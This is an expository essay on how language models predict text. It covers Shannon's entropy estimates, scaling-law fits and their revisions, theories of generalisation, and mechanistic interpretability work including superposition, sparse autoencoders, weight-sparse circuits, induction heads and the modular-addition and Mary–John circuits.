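In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, gave a way to measure how much there is to learn about English altogether. He estimated how many bits of information each character carries, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27 = 4.76 bits. Accounting for how common each character is reduces this to 4.03 bits. Knowing the previous character reduces it to 3.32, and knowing the previous two reduces it to about 3.1.

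Shannon had no tables for longer sequences, so he used people. He argued that anyone who speaks a language implicitly knows an enormous amount about its statistics. His subject guessed a passage letter by letter, learning the right answer after each guess, and got 89 of 129 characters right. The errors came mostly at the beginnings of words, where the sentence could go in more directions.

The guesses measure information because the letters guessed correctly are redundant. If you kept only the letters that the subject got wrong, a twin who guessed in the same way could reconstruct the whole passage. In a further test, the subject saw 100 characters of context and kept guessing until he found the next one. His first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Shannon calculated from the number of guesses that each character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, and concluded that ordinary English is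 roughly 75% redundant.

His samples were small and came from a single biography of Thomas Jefferson, so the range is rough. Still, the drop from 4.76 bits to about 1 means English has a lot of structure for a predictor to find, and letter pairs account for only about 1.4 bits of that drop. GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank equals about 4.4 bits per word. Using Shannon's average word length and counting the space, that is about 0.8 bits per character, which is within his range. The texts were different, so the comparison shows only that GPT-3 is roughly comparable to a good human guesser.

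### Scaling laws

If the structure is there, one can ask how quickly larger models and more text uncover it. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting the token and position tables. When there was plenty of training text, the loss followed a power law in the number of weights N:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. The loss falls steadily but slowly, and halving it would take about 9,000 times as many weights by this formula. The researchers advised spending most of any extra computing power on larger models. With ten times the computing power, the model should be about 5.5 times as large but the training text only 1.8 times as long. GPT-3 fits that advice, as it was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight.

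Two years later, Google DeepMind's researchers showed that this was bad advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. Shannon was trying to estimate this quantity, measured here per token. The second term is the extra loss from too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from too little training. Hoffmann's team found that N and D should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It beat GPT-3 and also Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens and had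 used about as much computing power as Chinchilla.

The constants in their formula later turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per weight, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed, and rounding had made the published numbers worse. The corrected formula is:

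L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

This one does agree with about 20 tokens per weight. It gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The difference is small, but Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 results to Kaplan's use of the same step-size schedule for every model, which made shorter runs look worse than they should. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes later experiments that closed the gap by correcting the count of operations, the warm-up at the start of training and the optimiser settings. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the figure of 20 tokens per weight minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, which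 is a narrower meaning than people often assume. Developers often deliberately train on far more tokens per weight, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

The formula itself is now in doubt. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026) found that increasing weights and text together reduces the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. The formula can't account for this because it adds the two terms, so extra weights reduce the loss by the same amount however much text there is. The researchers therefore raised A/N^α + B/D^β to a fitted power. For the largest runs in their own experiments, which they excluded from the fit, this cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7%. For the largest runs in another set of experiments, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. These revisions support the view in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)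 that a scaling law is a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

Even a perfect formula for the loss wouldn't predict which abilities a model will have. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On others, performance jumped suddenly, got worse as the loss fell, or showed no trend. Some of this comes from differences in training text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they learned from the same data. So the loss can help developers compare two models, but they can't use it to predict what a lower loss will bring or to learn how the model does any of it.

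### Why it works on sentences it hasn't seen

Scaling laws describe how much the loss on new text falls, but they don't explain why it falls. Gradient descent adjusts the model only to reduce its loss on the training text. A lookup table that stored the correct next word for every passage in that text would have a very low loss there and be useless on any other text.

Statistical learning theory should settle this. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain the theory with a buyer who learns to pick good mangoes by colour and softness. If the buyer considers only rules that separate good mangoes from bad with a straight line, a line that fits a large enough sample will probably work on the next mango too, because there are few enough such rules that a bad one is unlikely to fit by luck. If the buyer allows any boundary, however wiggly, some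 boundary will fit every past mango and still be wrong about the next. The theory guarantees good results on new cases only when the class of possible rules is simple enough for the amount of data.

Large neural networks can represent so many functions that these guarantees become useless. Even so, the networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. According to Douglas, the lack of useful guarantees was one reason many researchers before 2012 thought such networks impractical. They expected them to fit the training data and fail on new data.

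Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so each new batch is also a test, and a falling loss shows that they are getting better at predicting new text. But it doesn't explain why a correction made on one sentence improves the prediction of a different one.

Universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network can come as close as you like to any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. This means there are weights that predict English well, but there are also weights that reproduce the training text and output nonsense everywhere else. The theorems don't explain why gradient descent finds the first kind.

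One popular explanation is that networks favour simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes a direct test using functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers filled a network with random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Some functions came up again and again, whereas if all were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The frequent ones tended to be simple, meaning that a short description could reproduce their outputs.

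So even before training, simple functions take up far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones, and gradient descent may find them more easily for that reason. But when the researchers drew the random weights from a wider range, the preference for simple functions became too weak to outweigh the much larger number of complicated ones. The experiments also used functions of only seven inputs, which are far simpler than English.

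Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the reasoning itself. In the older theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a whole class of rules to success on new data, but no theorem does this for the simplicity of an individual trained network, which the newer accounts rely on. Sterkenburg and colleagues say that calling both "simple" makes the argument sound familiar and hides an assumption that the world is simple in the same way as the network. This seems right, and it matters for language because thirty years of work on the English Resource Grammar give little reason to think that English has a short description.

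Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, comes closer to a theorem. It starts from the fact that many settings of the weights compute the same function, so the best settings form large connected regions instead of isolated points. The theory focuses on how much room the weights have to vary while the loss stays near its best value. Suppose one weight adds w² to the loss and another adds w⁴. To keep the added loss below 0.0001, the first must stay within 0.01 of zero, but the second can be anywhere within 0.1, which gives it ten times as much room.

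Watanabe measures this room with the learning coefficient, λ, which is smaller when there is more room. For a learner that averages over all weight settings in proportion to how well they explain n examples, the expected extra loss on new data is about λ/n. A network with billions of weights can therefore behave like a much smaller model if its λ is small. But gradient descent follows a single path through the weights instead of averaging over all of them, so the result is only a possible explanation of why GPT-3 generalises well.

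A third account holds that prediction depends on a huge number of separate skills, each of which a network learns more or less completely or not at all. It learns common skills first because they reduce the loss most. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). After a network has learned the first n skills, the loss from the rest is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If n grows in proportion to the number of weights, the loss follows a power law like the ones researchers measured. Each skill can then appear suddenly while the total loss falls smoothly, which would explain some of the irregular tasks that Lourie and colleagues found.

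The scaling laws are weaker evidence for this picture than they first seemed. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers on random walks, sequences made by hopping between about 8,000 connected points. They linked the points at random, so the data had no steep ranking from common patterns to rare ones. The loss still followed a power law. When they trained instead on text from simplified models of English, the exponent for model size changed steadily as the text became simpler. The structure of the data therefore affects how fast the loss falls, but a power law alone doesn't show that a network has learned a ranked list of skills. To find out whether GPT-3 contains separate skills of this kind, researchers have to look for them in its weights.

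## Why the weights do not read as code

Programmers write most software as source code, with named variables and comments. A compiler then translates it into a binary, a long string of numbers that a processor can execute but people can barely read. Someone who has only the binary can still work out what the program does, which is called reverse engineering.

Chris Olah compares neural networks with compiled binaries in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). The weights correspond to the binary, and the network's design to the processor. The activations, the numbers the network calculates while it processes a text, correspond to the program's memory. A feature, such as "inside a quotation", corresponds to a variable.

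In his 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah pointed out that neural networks never had source code. Engineers choose a training objective, and training turns it directly into weights. He described the goal of mechanistic interpretability as turning those weights into something like source code.

### A binary without an original

The comparison explains how someone might understand a program with so many possible inputs. People reverse engineer an operating system by reading its instructions, not by trying every input. The instructions are finite in number and determine what happens on all inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description of everything it will do. Olah suspects that any interesting network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but he objects to treating the job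 as either trivial or impossible.

Reading the weights starts with finding out what the numbers they connect stand for. The instruction y = x + 5 is useless to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for, and so is a weight of 0.3 between two unknown numbers. Olah gives an example from a network that recognises images. A grid of weights between two of its neurons meant little until researchers knew that the first neuron responded to a dog's head facing right and the second to a dog's head with its neck. They could then see that the weights raised the second neuron's activation when the head was on the side where a head should be.

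But one advantage of reading a binary rather than a network is that the reverse engineer knows a readable program exists, because somebody wrote it. Nobody knows whether a readable equivalent of GPT-3 exists. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) are fairly optimistic about reading networks, but they allow that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

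An ordinary program also skips most of its code on any one run. If the user doesn't print anything, the printing instructions don't run, which is a clue to what they are for. GPT-3, by contrast, multiplies by nearly all its weights for every token. Many of those multiplications hardly affect the result, but nothing in the file marks which ones.

The other big difference between programs and neural networks is how they use memory. Olah notes that most bytes in a computer's memory represent a single thing, which makes it easier to divide into variables. A bank's program can store a customer's name without changing the account balance. The features in a neural network seem to share storage, so writing one disturbs others.

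### Three features in two numbers

The network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition. The smallest interesting case stores three features in two numbers.

Suppose a network has to record whether a text is inside a quotation, whether it is about banking, and whether it is in Polish. Two numbers are the coordinates of a point on a flat sheet, so the network can give each feature an arrow from the centre, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

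quotation = (0.5, 0.87)

banking = (−1, 0)

Polish = (0.5, −0.87)

The network stores several features by adding their arrows. A later layer reads one back by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's arrow. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the other two arrows is −0.5, which is the interference.

| Features present | Stored pair | Quotation score | Banking score | Polish score |
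|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Quotation and banking | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, its score is right and the other two scores are negative. A function that turns negative numbers into zero, much like the one in GPT-3's MLP layers, removes this interference. When two features are present, both of their scores are half what they should be. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the information is lost.

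Sharing two numbers among three features works best when the features rarely appear together. Suppose each is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others. Two or more then appear together in only about 3 texts in 10,000, and the squared error, summed over the three scores, averages about 0.00015. If the network instead gave two features a number each and ignored the third, the average error would be 0.01, about 66 times as much. If each feature were present in half of all texts, ignoring one would be slightly better, with an error of 0.50 against 0.56.

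Olah describes experiments in which small networks learned to make this trade-off. When the features were common, a network stored only as many as it had dimensions. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network stored more of them, eventually fitting five into two dimensions. Most features of language are rare in this sense. Few sentences, for example, are about Poland or cheese.

Large networks also have many more dimensions than a flat sheet, where a third arrow has to overlap with at least one of the first two. In the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3's residual stream, two arrows of length 1 pointing in random directions have a dot product of only about 1/√12,288, or 0.009. GPT-3 could therefore store far more than 12,288 features with very little interference between any two, as long as few of them are present at once.

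Superposition would explain why so many neurons make no sense on their own. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. If the first number in the example is a neuron, it is polysemantic, because it rises by 0.5 inside quotations and by 0.5 in Polish text. The network stores its features along the arrows, but someone who watches the neuron measures along a different line.

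Many neurons do respond to one recognisable thing. Olah thinks the function that follows each neuron encourages this because it acts on every neuron separately, much as a processor that works on bytes encourages programmers to keep one item in each byte. He suspects that these neurons represent the most common and important features, and that rarer features share neurons. Researchers can show superposition directly in small networks, but in 2023 Olah described the evidence from large ones as only suggestive.

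### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores its features along unknown arrows, a second network can search for them. This is what a sparse autoencoder does. Its input is the activations from one place in a language model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer, for a very large number of tokens. It turns each list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x:

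f = max(0, Wx + b)

rebuilt x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here W and b are the autoencoder's own weights, and d₁ is the arrow for the first feature. Training adjusts all of these to reduce:

loss = (squared distance between x and rebuilt x) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises the use of many features, and the number λ sets the balance between them. The arrows have a fixed length because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the arrows.

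In the example with three features, the pair (0.5, 0.87) can be described as one unit of "quotation", or as 1.5 units of "quotation" plus half a unit each of "banking" and "Polish", since equal amounts of all three cancel. Both descriptions reproduce the pair exactly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 2.5λ for the second, so training favours the one-feature description. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

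A sparse autoencoder produces a long list of unlabeled directions, called features. A person or another language model reads the passages in which each feature is strongest and guesses a label. The labels are often convincing, and for a few years sparse autoencoders were the most popular way to look for a network's variables.

However, the rebuilt activations don't quite match the originals. Researchers at OpenAI built an autoencoder with 16 million features for a single layer of GPT-4. According to a figure cited in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), when the researchers replaced that layer's activations with the rebuilt ones, GPT-4 predicted text no better than it had after 10% of its training. GPT-4 evidently uses something that the 16 million features leave out.

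The list of features also depends on the size of the autoencoder. A larger one may split a broad feature such as "number" into narrower ones for years, prices and page numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that in the extreme case each training example could have its own feature, which would amount to memorising the text. Two autoencoders that start from different random weights can also find partly different features in the same activations. These differences make it harder to treat features as the network's variables, because a program's variables shouldn't depend on the method used to read it.

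In 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tried using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. A simple classifier trained directly on the activations did better, especially on kinds of request it hadn't seen before. The team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders.

Interpreting a model may not always require a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. That is a lot of neurons for one rule of grammar, but a person could look at each of them.

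### Training with most weights at zero

Even a perfect list of features would not make the weights readable, because it would describe what is in the network's memory at a given moment but not the instructions that put it there. Each feature might still affect thousands of others, and some of those connections would exist only because features share storage. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes setting most weights to zero as a very straightforward way to avoid these accidental connections, though it takes far more computing power.

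Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each step of gradient descent, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited the activations so that about a quarter were nonzero at any time. With so few nonzero weights, each neuron had only a few inputs and outputs, which made the network less likely to spread one feature across many neurons.

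The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and another was to track whether a variable was a set or a piece of text. For each task, the team searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value and required a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

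A sparse model and an ordinary one predicted Python equally well, but the sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller at the same loss on the tasks. Freezing only the circuit made the rest of the sparse model do badly on the tasks.

The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a single neuron or a similar small part and an edge is a nonzero weight. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark, and another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text, where the model has to write the closing mark. A programmer would probably solve the problem the same way, by finding the opening mark and repeating it.

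The circuit for counting brackets is less like something a programmer would write. A Python list starts with a square bracket, and a list inside another list has to end with two closing brackets instead of one. An ordinary program would add one to a counter at each opening bracket and subtract one at each closing bracket. The sparse model instead uses an attention head to average an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. A second head then uses a high average to detect that one list is inside another.

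An average is less reliable than a count here because it also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than one bracket among 10. So the model should close long nested lists with only one bracket, and it did. When Gao and colleagues put an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list, the model closed the list with two. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed when the lists were long. The researchers had found a bug by reading the program, which is one of the main things people want from readable code.

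The three circuits that the researchers studied by hand were easy cases, chosen because they looked simple. Each took about a day, and the researchers already knew which task they were looking at. The quotation circuit's four main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and 9 of them belong to the circuit, so the team thinks someone could have found it without knowing the task. The bracket circuit's main parts have 283 connections, and parts that the explanation leaves out have another 1,217. In the more complex circuits, many nodes still did several jobs at once.

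The small circuits may also be partly products of the search. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker advantage on the third. Drori then tested a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to have learned it. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. Apparently, a search that can switch off any part of a model can create new behaviour from the parts that remain.

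The more obvious obstacle is computing power. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are built to multiply full matrices, so zeros scattered through a matrix save little computation. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3. If the ratio stayed the same at that size, training one would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

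Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights were more capable and easier to read. But the team couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and GPT-3 has thousands of times as many weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later review, still lists this limit and the cost as open problems.

To interpret models that already exist, Gao and colleagues tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one with what they call bridges. They trained the sparse model alongside the ordinary one, and before every attention and MLP layer they placed a small translator that converts the activations of one model into those of the other. They also trained mixtures of the two models, with some layers from each, to predict text as the ordinary model did. They then changed the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model and translated the change to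 the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark after a double one. A similar change to a signal for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect. The sparse model can thus serve as a partial guide to the ordinary one, though the evidence is limited to two signals in a small model.

### One weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) looks for a description of each weight that holds across all the text a model normally handles. If most weights had such descriptions, they would read rather like lines of code with comments.

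Their procedure sets a single weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change. A language model then reads the passages with the largest changes and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each of which predicts the tokens where the weight matters. To score a function, the researchers restore the weight only at the tokens it selects and measure how much of the damage this repairs. They then repeat the test, restoring the weight only at the other tokens. A function counts as good if the first test repairs at least 75% of the damage, the second repairs at most 25%, and the function selects no more than half of all tokens.

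One weight in Gao and colleagues' sparse model picks out the words "import" and "from", which Python programs use to load other code. Restoring the weight only at those words repaired all the damage caused by removing it, and restoring it everywhere else repaired none.

Most weights did not do so well. The strictest test checked each function on ten new samples of text, and the share of nonzero weights that passed was:

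| Model | Weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, since Drori's two models have the same design and learned from the same stories. The weights with the largest effects were the easiest to describe, and in the sparse models about a quarter of those passed. But everything a sparse model does comes from its nonzero weights, and at least 85% of those failed the test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most of the weights in a sparse model do have an explanation, because most are zeros, which are trivial to explain.

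The true share could be higher, because the functions nearly always depend on one token or its immediate neighbours and so can't express a condition such as "inside an open quotation" or "refers to a person". But even a weight that passes is only partly explained, since the function shows where the weight matters and not what it does there. In one neuron that responds to numbers, different weights mattered for numbers with one, two or three digits. Someone would still have to find out what the network does with that distinction.

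### Splitting the weights of ordinary models

Single weights are almost never the right unit for understanding an ordinary model, but small pieces that add up to the weights might be. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices. These are the simplest matrices other than zero, and each reads one direction of the activations and writes to one other direction.

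There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, so VPD adds requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights. For any token, the model should need as few of them as possible. Removing the other parts, in any combination, must not change the prediction.

The last condition must also account for parts that cancel each other out. Suppose one part raises the score for "check" by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that tested only their joint removal would call both unnecessary, although removing either alone would spoil the prediction. During training, VPD therefore searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal does the most damage, and adjusts the split to reduce that damage.

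Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They allowed up to 38,912 parts. Training used about 10,000 of these, and processing an average token required 205. Many parts had a recognisable role. For example, one part in an attention layer responded to the word "it", and another to forms of "to be". The parts often ran across several attention heads. Removing one part weakened the attention to recent tokens in several heads, so anyone who studied the heads separately would have missed that they performed this function together.

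The number of parts VPD used hardly changed when it was offered anywhere from half to four times the original 38,912. Methods closer to sparse autoencoders kept producing more features as they were given more room. VPD's parts therefore seem to depend more on the network and less on the settings.

The split is not yet accurate. The original model had a loss of 2.71, and all the parts together had 2.72. With only the parts that VPD marked as needed for each token, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had a loss that high after about a tenth of its training. A longer search for damaging removals also found some that broke the predictions completely, so some parts that VPD marked as unneeded did matter.

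The result is also no shorter than the matrices it replaces. Each part consists of a direction to read and a direction to write, which together take 1,536 or 3,840 numbers. Ten thousand parts therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million in the original matrices. The advantage is that only 205 parts matter at a time, and a person can study them separately.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (August 2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues tried to make the parts themselves small. They replace each matrix W with the product of two matrices, A and B, in which some entries are zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a limited set of numbers and writes to a limited set. A unit that reads 5 numbers and writes 5 needs only 10 weights but fills in 25 entries of W. Many such units can add up to nearly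 a full matrix.

A program chooses A and B to match W as closely as possible on typical activations, with a limit on the number of nonzero entries. For single matrices, in models as large as the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5-27B, this method reached the same accuracy as competing methods with less than 1% of the text. Its circuits for standard tasks also had fewer connections. To test whether the zeros explained this, the researchers split one GPT-2 matrix exactly into units without zeros, and the resulting circuits needed more connections.

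The errors add up when every matrix changes at once. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2 with a decomposition that had 26.8 million nonzero weights, and the loss was 3.90. Training only the nonzero weights a little further lowered the loss to 3.44. A model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but it needed 2.9 billion tokens of text, compared with 20.6 million for the decomposition.

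That is a large reduction, but the extra training rewarded good predictions of the next token rather than agreement with GPT-2, so the result is partly a new model. It also has about a third as many weights as the original matrices, far more than 1 in 1,000.

Yan and colleagues also checked whether a reader could make sense of six of the most important units in GPT-2's circuit for a task in which the model has to continue with a later year. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. The other two responded to syntax or to names, and it is not obvious how those help the model compare years.

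## What has been read out of trained networks

Researchers can work out how a network does one thing without translating all its weights. Since 2021 they have recovered several algorithms from transformers this way. Some account for nearly everything a tiny network does, while others account for only part of a single answer from a large network.

### Repeating what came before

One of the simplest algorithms found in trained networks predicts that a text will repeat itself. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers do this together.

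The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The running list at "sat" then records that the previous token was "cat". At the second "cat", the head in the later layer, called an induction head, has a query that matches any position whose previous token was "cat". "Sat" is the only match, so this head puts most of its weight there, copies "sat" to the end and raises its score. Once the program has added "sat", the same process favours "on", and so on through the rest of the sentence.

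The algorithm needs two layers because heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't use each other's outputs. In 2021, many of the same researchers found induction heads in two-layer transformers that had attention but no MLP layers. They did not find them in the one-layer versions.

Attention heads called induction heads find the previous occurrence of the current token and raise the score of the token that followed it. A programmer could write this rule in a line or two. Unlike an n-gram table, it also works for a surname that never appeared in the training text. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by showing the model a sequence of random tokens twice and checking which heads find the earlier match and copy the token after it.

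"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short early period, when the models also gained most of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The paper measured this ability by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. Switching off the induction heads in small models removed much of it. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and the paper called its case circumstantial.

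*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested somewhat larger models by switching off all their induction heads. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance on made-up sequences, while a model with 3 billion weights did much worse than before but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

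The algorithm also seems simple in the weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a simplified transformer on a minimal task can move its weights in only 19 independent directions. In their experiments, three of these directions accounted for the appearance of an induction head.

### Adding on a clock

The most complete explanation of a trained transformer is of one that only does addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, which is like adding on a clock with 113 hours. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

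The method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 8 is 3. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes a = 210° and 8 becomes b = 240°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of the hour on the clock face. It combines them with two trigonometric identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

With cos a = −0.87, sin a = −0.5, cos b = −0.5 and sin b = −0.87, the first line gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

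The network still has to turn this angle into a score for every possible answer. If c is the angle of an answer, its score is:

cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) × cos c + sin(a + b) × sin c

This score is largest when c equals a + b. Here 3 gets 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 get 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

A lead of 0.13 is small, and on a 113-hour clock the runner-up would score 0.998. The network therefore does the same calculation at five different speeds and adds the scores. On the 12-hour clock, a second calculation might turn 150 degrees per hour instead of 30. The score for 3 would still be 1, but the scores for 2 and 4 would be −0.87. When the two calculations are added, the score for 3 is 2, and no other answer scores more than 1.

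Tests by Nanda and colleagues show that this account covers almost everything the network does. They found that 433 of its 512 neurons closely followed a formula in sines and cosines at a single speed. When they replaced those neurons' activations with the formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy stayed the same. When they instead removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

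The experiment also shows one way a network can learn to handle examples it hasn't seen. Training used only 30% of the possible pairs, and the network began by memorising them. The clock method then developed gradually over about 8,000 rounds, while accuracy on the other pairs barely improved. Finally, a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on the other pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never got beyond memorising.

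A programmer would have written this program as (a + b) % 113, and would be unlikely to think of using cosines. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes an alternative to the clock method, nicknamed "Pizza", that researchers found in transformers trained on the same task. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), one network can contain several methods at once. Knowing what function a network computes is therefore not enough to determine how the network computes it.

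### Choosing Mary over John

Redwood Research's *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit is in the smallest GPT-2, a model of ordinary English with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. On such sentences, the model gives the right name an average probability of 49% and ranks it above the repeated name 99.3% of the time.

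Wang and colleagues traced the choice to 26 heads of seven types:

| Type of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", records that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Induction | Uses that copy as another way to detect the repetition |
| S-inhibition | At "to", reduces the weight that name movers give to "John" |
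| Name mover | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name that gets its attention |
| Backup name mover | Copies "Mary" if the name movers are off |

The algorithm is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the name "John" and the position where it first occurs, and the position has the larger effect. Passing on the position resembles a programmer's use of a pointer, which is a record of where something is stored.

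The researchers discovered the backup heads by accident when they switched off all the name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. They expected the model to fail, but the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 learned this because its training randomly switched off parts of the network. Switching off part of GPT-2 can therefore change little even when the model normally uses that part, whereas a line of ordinary code that can be deleted without effect is probably unnecessary.

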